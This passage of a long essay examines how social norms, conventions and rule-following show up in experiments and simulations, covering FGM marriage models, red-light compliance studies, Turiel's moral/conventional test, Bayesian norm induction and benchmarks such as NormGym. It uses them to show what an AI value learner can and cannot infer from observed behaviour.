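In every row of the table, the preferences belong to the parents. The girl suffers the pain and lasting harm, but she is usually too young to have a say. In the Ethiopian regions of Afar and Amhara, about 90% of cut women were cut before age five. The girl's suffering enters the marriage model only as part of *c*, and only to the extent that her parents consider it. Whether the practice is a custom, a convention, a social norm or a moral norm, a value learner could work out *b* and *c* exactly and still know nothing about what she would have chosen.

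Asking girls what they want would be better than inferring it from their parents' behavior, but an older girl's answer may depend on whether her friends have been cut. The title of an interview study with women in Mogadishu and Kismayo, *I just wanted to be like everyone else…*, expresses a conditional preference. A girl who feels this way might want to be cut if all her friends have been, and prefer not to be if none of them have.

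Adult women can describe what happened to them, but they may have no way to judge its effects. Mackie recounts interviews in which infibulated Sudanese women said that they urinated normally but, when asked how long it took, said about 15 minutes. They had been cut as children, like every other woman they knew, so they had nothing to compare it with.

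## Waiting at a red light alone: conditional and unconditional rule-following

In the cases so far, people who broke with a practice often risked a collision, a neighbor's scorn or harm to a daughter's marriage prospects. A pedestrian who crosses an empty street against a red light risks almost nothing, but many people wait anyway. Bicchieri's formula for social norms left this case unexplained.

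The pedestrian might be waiting out of habit, in case someone is watching from a window, or because she thinks people should obey the law. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo recreated her situation on a computer screen in *Why people follow rules* (2025). In experiments with 14,034 participants, they removed the witnesses, victims and penalties that usually accompany a rule, and later restored some of them.

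### A traffic light with no traffic

Most participants were Americans who did small paid jobs on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk.

1. The participant started with 20 points, worth $1, and lost one point for every second she took to finish.
2. She clicked a button to move a circle to a red light, where it stopped.
3. She could click again whenever she liked to send the circle over the finish line.
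4. The light turned green after 12 seconds. According to the instructions, the rule was to wait until then.

Participants usually earned $0.35 if they waited and $0.85 if they went straight through. They were anonymous and alone, nobody else gained or lost by what they did, and there was no penalty for breaking the rule.

Of the 4,970 participants who went straight from the instructions to the task, 70% waited. Another 2,762 first had to work out what they would earn by waiting and by moving early, and 58% of them waited. Some people in the first group probably complied without thinking about the cost. *The Rules We Live By* describes such automatic compliance as common, occurring when something familiar in the situation brings the rule to mind. But 60% also complied in a version without a traffic light, where they had to wait in a gray area until a cross disappeared.

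Waiting is also easier for patient people, and those who described themselves as patient complied more often. *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a task without waiting. Its 7,033 participants steered a circle to a fork where one branch paid $1 and the other 50 cents, and the rule was to take the 50-cent branch. Between 51 and 62% followed the rule, which suggests that patience is not the main reason people comply.

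The supplement to *Why people follow rules* reports one exception to these high rates. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2021, only 25% of participants complied. The researchers distrust this result because 60% of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40% had done a similar task before. These are good reasons to discount it, though even participants who hadn't done a similar task complied only 32% of the time.

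The stakes were small in all of these experiments. Waiting at the light cost about 50 cents, although that was more than half of what a participant could earn from the task. Far fewer people might follow a pointless rule that cost them a day's pay.

Participants still had expectations about others when they were alone. Gächter and colleagues described the task to people who had not done it and asked them to guess how many participants had waited. The median guess was 60%, close to the actual share. A separate group rated both choices using Krupka and Weber's method, and about 90% rated breaking the rule as socially inappropriate. People thus had both empirical and normative expectations about a pointless rule they had just read. Some of those who waited may have been following what amounts to a social norm, even though no one else was present.

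### One question at five levels

To find out whose compliance depended on these expectations, Gächter and colleagues asked a new group of participants to choose between following and breaking the rule in five scenarios. In the first, 0 to 20% of other participants followed the rule, in the second 21 to 40%, and so on up to 81 to 100%. Another group faced five similar scenarios about how many others disapproved of breaking the rule.

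Participants knew that one of the five scenarios matched the result of an earlier study, but not which one. Their choice in that scenario determined whether they received $0.35 or $0.85, so they had a reason to take all five seriously. The questions resemble those about the diner and her tray, except that here the answers could affect how much participants were paid.

| Choices across the five scenarios | When others' compliance varied | When others' disapproval varied |
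|---|---|---|
| Always followed the rule | 20% | 19% |
| Never followed it | 34% | 29% |
| Followed it only above a certain level | 31% | 30% |
| No steady pattern | 15% | 22% |

People in the third row have a conditional preference, with thresholds that can differ from person to person.

When at least 81% of others complied, 56% of participants chose to follow the rule. They included the 20% who always followed, the 31% who had a threshold, and about 5% with no steady pattern. A population in which 56% always follow the rule and 44% never do would have the same compliance rate, so an observer who saw only that rate could not tell the two populations apart. But if almost no one else complied, the rate in the second population would stay at 56%, while in the experiment it fell to 28.5%.

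Even the people who always followed the rule may have had different reasons. Someone who hears that hardly anyone complies may still believe that most people disapprove of breaking the rule. If disapproval is all that matters to her, she will follow the rule in all five compliance scenarios and seem not to care what others think. Because different people answered the two sets of questions, the share who would have followed the rule throughout both is unknown and could be well below 19%.

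### Seeing others break the rule

Stated choices may differ from what people do when they see others going through the light. In another experiment, 7,312 participants did the task alone and then repeated it, either alone or while watching up to six other circles that replayed the movements of earlier participants. Of those who repeated it alone, 77% waited.

Seeing everyone else wait made little difference. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker lowered compliance by about 8 percentage points. When all six others broke the rule, 55% of participants still waited. Some of the effect lasted. When participants next did the task alone, those who had seen only rule-breakers were about 12 points less likely to wait than those who had seen only compliance.

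In the experiment with the fork, a single rule-breaker among seven others also lowered compliance. Bicchieri and Gächter's team had grouped participants by the colors they saw in an ambiguous photograph of a dress. The team expected a rule-breaker from a participant's own group to have more influence, but found no difference.

Watching others also changed what people thought was acceptable. After seeing six people break the rule, 42% of raters judged breaking it at least somewhat socially appropriate, compared with about 10% of those who had seen nobody. As in Riyadh and Somalia, information relevant to one kind of expectation may therefore change the other too.

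Among six rule-breakers, 55% of participants waited, almost twice the 28.5% who said they would comply if hardly anyone else did. The two situations are not quite the same, because six strangers are weak evidence of how everybody else behaves, and these participants had already done the task once. Many of them also didn't have to work out the cost of waiting, but compliance never fell below 40% even among those who did.

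The stated choices also seem too low for people who did the task alone. A straight line fitted to them puts compliance at roughly

0.22 + 0.39*p*,

where *p* is the share of others whom people expect to comply. If they expect 60%, this gives 45%, but 58% of the participants who had worked out the cost actually waited.

The same line gives a rough estimate of where compliance would settle if expectations kept adjusting to behavior. Compliance would fall until the share of people who complied equaled the share people expected to comply, which happens when *p* = 0.22 + 0.39*p*, or at about 36%. Adding a second sample of participants raises the figure to about 47%. Compliance would not collapse completely, because some people follow the rule whatever others do, but it could fall well below the rate an observer first saw.

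### Adding a charity and a penalty

Gächter and colleagues then gave participants further reasons to comply. In one version, breaking the rule canceled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. Two other versions kept this rule and added a 10% or 90% chance that a rule-breaker would lose all their earnings from the task. With a 10% chance, participants who went straight through would still earn about 77 cents on average, compared with 35 cents for waiting. With a 90% chance, they would earn less than 9 cents on average.

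Separate groups answered the questions about the five scenarios for each version. The last column averages the results for compliance and disapproval.

| Consequence of breaking the rule | Share who waited | Share who chose to follow in all five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 27% |
| The Red Cross loses $1 | 61% | 39% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | 41% |
| The same, with a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% | 57% |

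The donation raised compliance by only 7 percentage points, but it raised the share of people who always chose to follow the rule by 12. Some people who would otherwise have waited only if others did may have had their own reason to wait when the Red Cross would lose money if they didn't.

The share of people who always followed the rule more than doubled from the first row to the last. The added penalty made breaking the rule against people's own interest, whatever others did, but it is unlikely to have given them a deeper respect for rules. An unconditional preference in Bicchieri's sense can therefore come from respect for the rule, concern for a charity or self-interest. A value learner could not infer which of these motives a person had from only the fact that their choice did not depend on others.

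### Moral norms and Turiel's test

Bicchieri defines a moral norm as a rule that people follow out of conviction, whatever others do or expect. Guilt is not enough to identify a moral norm because, according to *The Rules We Live By*, people can come to value a social norm so highly that they feel guilt and remorse when they break it. That guilt only reinforces the social norm, and compliance still depends on expectations about others. Questions about the five scenarios test for that dependence but not for conviction.

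Psychologists have tried to identify moral judgments in another way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg believed that young children see all rules as imposed by adults. In the 1970s, Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel set out to show that children recognize different kinds of rules. In his method, a researcher describes a child who, for example, pushes another child off a swing or comes to school in pajamas, and then asks several questions.

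1. Was that wrong?
2. Would it still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, or if the principal said it was fine?
3. Would it be wrong at another school, or at another time?
4. Why is it wrong?

Turiel classified a judgment as moral if the child thought the act was wrong regardless of what an authority said, and wrong in other places too. He classified it as conventional if the child thought that an authority could make the act acceptable and that it might be fine elsewhere. (These "conventional" rules need not be conventions in Lewis's sense. A ban on chewing gum in class doesn't solve a coordination problem.)

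Most children could tell moral rules from conventional ones by age four. They typically thought that hitting and stealing were wrong even without a rule, because someone gets hurt, but that calling the teacher by her first name was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Piaget and Kohlberg had therefore underestimated young children's ability to make this distinction.

Turiel also held that moral judgments concern harm, justice or rights. Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged this with a study in Bhubaneswar, India, where orthodox Hindus judged it morally wrong for a son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel and colleagues replied that these people did see a harm, because they believed that eating the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation.

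Jonathan Haidt and colleagues then asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts chosen to be harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. They also asked whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife, the poorer of the two Brazilian cities, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral wrongs. Social class made a bigger difference than the city.

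A more serious problem for the test is that its criteria sometimes give different results for the same act. Shaun Nichols found that American college students thought a breach of etiquette was wrong whatever an authority said, but not wrong everywhere. Two later studies went beyond schoolyard offenses to acts such as whipping and slavery, and found that people's answers often did not fit Turiel's moral pattern. Other researchers dispute those studies' methods, and according to the encyclopedia, whether the test identifies moral judgments remains an open question.

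Philosophers also disagree about what separates moral from conventional judgments. In an article also called *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Nicholas Southwood argues that the difference lies in the role social practices play in the grounds for the judgment, not in the form or content of a principle. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, doubts that moral judgment is a distinct kind of judgment.

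### Whether waiting shows a moral value

The people who always waited seem to meet the part of Bicchieri's definition that concerns others, but Turiel's second question suggests a different classification. If the experimenter had told them there was no rule, waiting would have meant giving up 50 cents for nothing, and few people would have thought it wrong to go. Nobody asked them this, but if their waiting depended on someone having made a rule, Turiel would call the rule conventional.

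Perhaps these people have a moral conviction about following rules rather than about waiting. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI versus humans as authority figures*, asked 977 Americans what people should do in a similar task. The median answer was that they should always follow the rule, and participants whose answers were closer to this were more likely to comply. The fork experiment also suggests that the conviction is about rules in general. The better-paid branch was on the left for some participants and on the right for others, so the rule required some to turn right and others to turn left. A preference for one side would therefore poorly explain why most people complied.

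A value learner that ignored the instructions and applied the softmax rule would wrongly infer from a compliance rate of 58% that waiting is worth slightly more to people than the 50 cents it costs. An assistant that acted on this estimate might make its users wait at lights that control nothing. To correct the mistake, the learner would need to see what the same people do when the rule changes or when there is no rule.

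People whose compliance depends on others can still have moral views. Someone may think it is wrong to cheat on taxes but stop paying in full once everybody else cheats, because she thinks the burden should be shared. She might hold that belief about fairness whatever others do.

### When the rule comes from ChatGPT

In most of these experiments, the person who set the rule also ran the study and paid the participants, so participants may have complied because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Researchers usually consider this a problem, but Gächter and colleagues argue that it is not a flaw here, because a rule is by nature a demand on behavior. Their argument is reasonable for laws and workplace instructions but less convincing for social norms, which people usually pick up from one another without anyone announcing them.

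Suri and colleagues varied who had chosen the rule. Participants saw 20 coins, each worth 10 cents, which disappeared one per second until the participant pressed a button. The rule was to press it only after a minus sign had changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20. Half the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half learned that another participant had.

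Participants followed ChatGPT's rule about as often as the human's (64.3% and 63.9%), although the researchers had expected them to follow the human's more often. The two groups also had similar beliefs about what others would do and approve of, and gave similar answers to the questions about the five scenarios.

| Choices across the five scenarios | ChatGPT's rule | Another participant's rule |
|---|---|---|
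| Always followed, whatever others did | 31% | 34% |
| Never followed, whatever others did | 22% | 20% |
| Always followed, whatever others thought | 35% | 37% |
| Never followed, whatever others thought | 18% | 15% |

More people always followed the rule here than in the traffic-light study. One possible reason is that these participants had just done the task, and those who had complied may have wanted their answers to match what they had done.

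Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to another participant (an average of 3.9 versus 5.7 on an 11-point scale). Those who felt closer to whoever had chosen the rule were more likely to say they would follow it in the five scenarios. But closeness was not significantly related to whether they had actually followed it, so here too people's stated choices imperfectly predicted their behavior.

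These results do not show that people regard ChatGPT as a legitimate authority. The researchers wrote the rule and asked ChatGPT in 100 separate chats whether it would adopt the rule. It agreed in 45 of them. Participants still read the rule in a researcher's instructions, so both groups may have been obeying the researcher. The rule also affected nobody else, and people might care more about who made a rule if it could hurt someone.

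An AI system that gives instructions may change the behavior it learns from. Suppose an assistant tells its users to fill in a short form before every request, and 64% of them do. If it treats this as evidence of what they want, it will conclude that most of its users like filling in the form.

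## AI systems that must learn a community's rules by watching

Participants in the red-light experiments read the rule in their instructions, but a newcomer to an office or a foreign country usually has to infer the rules from what people do and how they react. An AI system that works among people will usually have to do the same. Researchers have studied how people make these inferences, written programs that make them, and tested whether language models can make them too.

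### What people conclude from one tray

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) used a case much like the cafeteria one. Bailey finishes eating in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In a second scenario, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy either asks Avery to pick it up or says nothing.

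Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans about these scenarios. Some participants estimated how likely the norm was to exist, what each character wanted, and how the characters would act with and without the norm. The researchers fed these estimates into several statistical models, then checked whether the models could predict what other participants concluded after learning what the characters did.

In the main models, everyone in the restaurant is subject to the same norm, but each person has their own desires. Bailey's choice is therefore evidence about a rule that also applies to Casey, and an observer can combine many strangers' choices into one judgment about that rule. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' conclusions (1 would be a perfect match).

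| What the model assumes | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires, and both affect actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms do not affect desires, but both affect actions | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Only desires matter | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Only norms matter | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favor the model in the first row, but the tray scenario gives it little support. A model without norms did equally well there, and the models in the second and third rows did better. However, participants had estimated that a norm would make Bailey more likely to want to return the tray, which contradicts the second row, and more likely to return it whatever Bailey wanted, which contradicts the third.

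The desire-only model can't be the full explanation. Participants' belief in the norm fell when Bailey left the tray and rose again when Casey objected, and a model without norms can't represent that belief. The model may have done so well because many of the conclusions it had to predict were about what Bailey and Casey wanted. The litter scenario distinguishes the models better, and the first model fits best there.

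Many participants were already certain that both norms existed, so the study is better evidence of how people revise their belief in a familiar norm than of how they discover an unfamiliar one.

### Why a rebuke is informative

Suppose an observer thinks a restaurant is equally likely to have or not have a norm of returning trays. People return their trays 80% of the time if there is a norm and 40% if there isn't. Bystanders rebuke someone who leaves a tray 30% of the time if there is a norm and 2% if there isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the following beliefs.

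| What the observer has seen | Belief that the norm exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Bailey leaves the tray | 25% |
| Bailey leaves the tray and Casey says nothing | 19% |
| Bailey leaves the tray and Casey asks Bailey to return it | 83% |

People often say nothing even when someone breaks a rule, so Casey's silence is only weak evidence that there is no rule. A rebuke would be strong evidence of a rule, because people seldom correct strangers without one. With these invented numbers, one rebuke is nearly as strong evidence as seeing four people return their trays.

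A rebuke also helps an observer tell a rule from a shared desire, which watching more people return their trays would not do. Almost everyone on a rainy street carries an umbrella, and an observer who assumed that people's desires were unrelated would take this as overwhelming evidence of a rule. But nobody scolds a pedestrian for getting wet, which suggests that people carry umbrellas because they want to stay dry.

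Casey might object only out of a personal dislike of mess, so the models give the bystander desires too. People may also enforce a rule they privately reject. So a rebuke is better evidence that breaking a rule has consequences than that the community approves of the rule.

### Turning the inference into a program

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built this reasoning into simulated agents. The agents live on a grid where they gather apples, which grow back more slowly when the nearby river is dirty. Some agents are cleaners, some are farmers, and each has its own territory. A newcomer learns the rules by watching the others.

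1. It starts with 68 candidate rules, such as "don't pick apples in someone else's territory", and gives each a low probability.
2. It watches what the other agents do.
3. For each rule, it calculates how likely those actions would be if the rule held and if it did not. It assumes that the others choose by the softmax rule and dislike breaking norms.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate.
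5. When it acts, it takes into account both its own reward and the expected cost of breaking a rule.

The value of an action to the newcomer is

*R* − Σ *P*(rule) × *C*(rule),

where *R* is its own reward, the sum covers every rule the action would break, *P* is the probability that the rule exists, and *C* is the cost of breaking it. Suppose an apple in a neighbor's territory is worth 3 and breaking the rule costs 5. If the newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that the rule exists, taking the apple is worth 3 − 0.25 = 2.75. At 95%, it is worth 3 − 4.75 = −1.75, so the newcomer leaves it. (To save computation, the agents in the experiments simply followed any rule above a certain probability, or a random selection that favored likelier rules.)

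Suppose the newcomer sees another agent pass up such an apple. Under the softmax rule with σ set to 1, an agent does this 5% of the time if the community has no rule against taking the apple and 88% of the time if it has one. One observation raises the newcomer's belief in the community rule from 5% to 49%, and a second raises it to 95%. The second observation can be of a different agent, because the newcomer assumes the same rule applies to everyone.

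In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five rules. The newcomer learned most of them within 300 steps, while earlier programs that learned by trial and error needed millions. On average, it ended up accepting about four of the five real rules (83%) and about nine others, so only 32% of the rules it accepted were real.

Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones, while others reflected chance features of the environment. The cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while pollution was above 55% and concluded that moving was then forbidden. It also missed the real rule that farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples. This rule was hard to follow because farmers had to catch the cleaners first, and the newcomer was only about 40% confident that it existed.

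The calculation takes the other agents' desires as given, so an agent that simply disliked apples would look like a rule-follower. Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes the opposite mistake, as with Ben's trays. It ignores the rule and infers a dislike of apples. A sanction would help separate the two explanations. Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out of their experiments, but point out that sanctions provide evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it.

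### When a community has more than one set of rules

Oldenburg and Tan's agents assume that everyone already knows a single shared set of norms and follows it, apart from occasional violations. This assumption makes learning much easier, because a newcomer does not have to work out what each agent believes about the norms. The norms can still differ between visible roles, such as cleaners and farmers.

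The assumption can mislead a newcomer badly if the population is divided. Suppose half the agents always leave their neighbors' apples because of a rule, and the other half have no such rule and always take them. In the example above, each apple left alone multiplies the odds of a rule by about 19 and each apple taken divides them by about 8, so seeing one of each more than doubles the odds. After seeing ten of each, the newcomer is 99.6% sure that everyone follows the rule, though only half the agents do.

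If the newcomer assumed that breaking the rule costs 10 instead of 5, one observation of each kind would divide the odds that the rule exists by about 50, and it would soon be sure that there is no rule. Both conclusions are wrong, and which one the newcomer reaches depends on the cost it assumed, which it never observed. In the villages of Gezira, where families who cut their daughters live next door to families who do not, a learner would need considerably more data, because it would have to allow for several sets of rules and work out which family follows which.

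The assumption that others already know the rules can also create rules. In another experiment, three agents started with no rules. When an agent was unsure whether a rule existed, it would try following it, and the others took this as evidence that the rule existed. The agents came to agree on a set of norms without any punishment, much as the players of the naming game agree on a name. Many of these norms served no purpose, but they probably survived partly because the researchers had programmed the agents to dislike breaking any rule they believed in.

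### Picking out a convention from a little data

Learning an existing convention can take less data, because a program may be able to work out the possible conventions in advance. A simulated driver trained through self-play, which means practicing with copies of itself, will learn to keep to the same side as its copies, but it is as likely to settle on the left as on the right.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), Lerer and Peysakhovich add some observations of the group's behavior to self-play. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that this enlarges the set of starting points from which self-play leads to the group's convention.

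For example, suppose the driver gains 1 for being on the same side as its copy, which keeps right with probability *p*. Keeping right is better if *p* is above 0.5. If the driver also gets a bonus of 0.4 for matching a few recorded drivers, all of whom keep right, then keeping right is better if *p* is above 0.3, so 70% of the possible starting points lead to the correct side instead of 50%.

The observations only have to steer self-play toward one of the solutions it could find without them. The method is therefore poorly suited to rules that go against an agent's self-interest, because self-play would tend to train compliance away unless the simulation also included the reactions of people who mind when someone breaks the rule.

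### A test with fifty hidden norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn rules they could not already know. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café and has to complete a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The café has one hidden rule from a list of 50, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, or lining up in a zigzag. Another rule on the list sends people in orange, green and blue shirts to different exits.

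An agent can break the rule, but a red X appears on any agent that does. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and write down its best guess at the rule. The researchers then freeze that guess and test the newcomer in new situations where the shortest route to its goal would break the rule. It succeeds only if it finishes the task without a violation.

| Who controlled the newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
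|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller models (Ministral-3-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Llama-3.2-11B) almost never succeeded. The main difficulty was discovering the rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when told the rule.

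The human figure is based only on the best performance on each rule. Fifty people each tried two rules from a set of 25, so each rule had about four attempts. The result shows that people can solve the task, but not how well a typical person does.

The models' guesses improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both others' experience and their own.

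In one NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to stay at least a certain distance from anyone in a different group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents came closer than that 173 times without a penalty. NormGym marks every violation with a red X, so any one of those unpenalized moves disproved the belief. The model revised it only after being penalized itself.

When a rule applies to everyone, another agent's penalty is as informative as one's own. The models did not treat the two as equally informative, although the way the penalties were presented may explain part of the difference. The prompt singled out the newcomer's own penalties, and its record of recent steps also noted them, so other agents' penalties were less prominent.

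Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer, by contrast, learned entirely from watching. Its task was easier in one respect, because it only had to choose among 68 rules it already had, while a language model in NormGym had to come up with the rule on its own.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen3-VL on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from 0 to at most 13.7%, and watching other agents still hardly changed its guesses. A care home robot that learned this way would find out what bothers residents only after upsetting them.

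### Copying habits along with rules

In NormGym, a red X shows which action broke the rule. Real disapproval is often vaguer. A group may stop replying to someone without explaining why. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, recreated this with a newcomer running on Gemma 3 4B and two established agents running on GPT-5 nano. All three answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and the newcomer did better if the others shared their reasoning. The established agents shared it only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden rule, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "plok" instead of "therefore", and otherwise answered "No response."

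Newcomers that had only a memory of earlier discussions largely failed to follow the rules, even with Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a second language model that studied the discussions and edited the newcomer's messages. Averaged over several versions of this approach, messages followed the rule about 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B as the editor, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 nano.

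Some failures came from difficulty following a rule rather than discovering it. Messages followed rules about inserting a symbol or phrase 61% of the time, but rules about using a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. A model may identify the rule that "true" must appear exactly twice and still use the word too many or too few times.

The researchers next gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. In one discussion, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, and the habits were a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The editor concluded that every message had to contain all four. Editors that followed the real rule more often also copied more of the habits. Methods that compared accepted messages with rejected ones reduced the copying somewhat but did not solve the problem.

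A careful observer could have ruled out many of these habits as rules. If one member uses stars, another doesn't, and the group accepts both, stars can't be required.

A newcomer who is unsure whether a habit is required should still sometimes copy it. Suppose adding a star reduces the newcomer's utility by 0.01 and exclusion reduces it by 1. The newcomer should add the star if there is more than a 1% chance that the group requires it. But if the habit is opening every message with a sonnet, which reduces utility by 0.5, the newcomer should copy it only if the chance is above 50%.

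Children often copy an adult's pointless actions, apparently because they take them to be the proper way of doing things, but they seem to copy less when copying has a drawback for them. Wynn and colleagues tested AI agents for the same selectivity by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the established agents long-winded habits, including writing sonnets. The newcomer and its editor both knew about the limit. Accuracy and rule-following dropped sharply for nearly all the models and methods, and both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B.

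The researchers infer that the editors kept copying and ran out of room for the answer and the rule. This is the most likely explanation, but a drop in rule-following is only indirect evidence of copying.

A stronger model did better in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents a meaningless habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. In one of the two failures, it took the pauses to mean that there were rules about waiting one's turn. GPT-5.6 Sol may be better at this than the models in *Reading the Room*, or the red X may make the task easier than silence does.

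### Silly rules and Awá arrows

A learner that ignored every pointless habit would make a different mistake, because communities also enforce pointless rules. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, and "important" if it does. A dress code is silly in this sense, however much it means to people, while a speed limit is important. An arbitrary rule can also be important, such as which side of the road to drive on, because keeping to the agreed side prevents collisions.

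One example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the arrows warm. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that used inverse reinforcement learning to learn how to make a good arrow might sensibly leave out smoking the feathers and keeping the arrows warm.

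But one Awá man does make his arrows differently, much longer than the others' and with brightly colored feathers. The rest of the village mocks him, and he is the only man who does not socialize with them. Their reaction is evidence that the usual methods are rules as well as habits, just as Casey's rebuke is evidence of a norm about trays.

### How pointless rules might help useful ones

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules show people whether their neighbors still enforce rules. In their simulation, members of a group meet in pairs. When a meeting involves an important rule, one member gains 1 if the other is willing to punish violations and loses 1 otherwise. Belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. A meeting that involves a silly rule brings no gain or loss, but still reveals whether the other member is a punisher.

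This matters most when members are unsure about one another. Suppose a member thinks 60% of the others are punishers. If she bases this belief on about 50 earlier meetings, meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 59%. If she bases it on the equivalent of two meetings, one non-punisher lowers it to 40%, and leaving becomes more attractive. When nine out of ten situations involve silly rules, she can observe ten people while risking a loss with only one.

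The researchers made members less sure how many punishers their group had, in groups where 60% actually were punishers. If the burden of showing one's willingness to punish was low enough, about 75% of the groups with many silly rules survived the whole simulation, keeping around half their members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. In stable groups whose members already knew one another well, silly rules burdened members without benefiting them.

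Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found another possible benefit. Their simulated agents ate berries worth 4 points each, but one kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, the value of later berries fell to 1 point. The delay made it hard for an agent to learn which berry had caused the harm.

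The researchers compared three worlds. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it appeared to the others to change color. If another agent punished it, the punished agent lost 35 points and the punisher gained 15. An agent that punished anyone else lost 20. In the third world, eating a harmless berry was also taboo.

The agents did better with the useful taboo than with none, and better still when the pointless taboo was added. The pointless taboo gave them more practice at recognizing and punishing violators, and this skill carried over to the useful one. Agents then punished violations earlier and more reliably, which taught them to avoid the poison.

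Both results come from simulations with favorable assumptions. Köster and colleagues chose the taboos themselves and rewarded agents for enforcing them, and the agents started with no knowledge of punishment. Adults who already know how to enforce rules would presumably gain less from practicing on silly ones. The simulations show that silly rules can support important ones, but they don't show that any particular dress code does.

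### Whether to discard silly rules

Even without these simulations, a learner has a reason to keep track of silly rules, because an assistant that ignored them could get its user mocked or excluded, like the man with the long arrows.

An AI system might also discard a useful rule because it looks silly. Many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution before eating it. Köster and colleagues note that people often do not know why they do this, but that eating maize without this step can harm their health over the long term. An observer who saw no benefit after a few meals might drop the step. The agents in the berry experiment faced the same difficulty, because the poisonous berry was initially as rewarding as any other.

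But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a learner that can't follow every rule should give up the silly ones before the important ones. In a fire, for example, a care-home robot should ignore a rule about which door to use but still avoid knocking over the residents.

They also argue that silly rules can vary from place to place for no reason, while important rules usually vary only for a reason. A learner should therefore be more confident that another town has speed limits than that it has the same dress code. Driving on the right is an exception, because it is important but differs between countries largely by accident. A learner that relied only on variation could mistake it for a silly rule.

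A better approach is to keep separate estimates of whether people enforce a rule, whether following it benefits anyone, and where it applies. The Awá's mockery answers only the question about enforcement. (Whether an assistant should follow every rule that people enforce is a separate question, which comes up in the next section.)

AI systems could also affect these rules. If silly rules do help people see whether others still enforce norms, many machines that ignore silly rules could make that harder to see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether self-driving cars could have this effect on highways. They also raise the opposite possibility, that machines that learn and enforce silly rules could make those rules more rigid and change what they mean to people.

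## What each kind of regularity tells a value learner

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an account of norms based only on behavior could not distinguish a shared rule of fairness from the habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. One difference is that people would keep brushing their teeth even if they thought everyone else had stopped. The table compares what a value learner may infer from six kinds of regularity, assuming it knows which kind it is observing. The last column gives evidence that would help it identify the kind.

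| Regularity | What it may infer | What it may not infer | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared habit | People want the thing itself or expect it to do them good | That anyone would mind if others stopped | Behavior stays the same when people learn that others have stopped |
| Convention | Matching the others is better than being the odd one out | That the current pattern is better than the alternatives | A switch between equilibria, or communities that settled on different ones |
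| Descriptive norm | People prefer to do this while they believe others do | That they would choose it if others did not | Behavior changes with beliefs about what others do, even if nobody thinks one ought to do it |
| Social norm | Complying is better than a breach when others comply and expect it | That people are glad to comply | Behavior changes with beliefs about what others approve of; people rebuke breaches; some pay to opt out |
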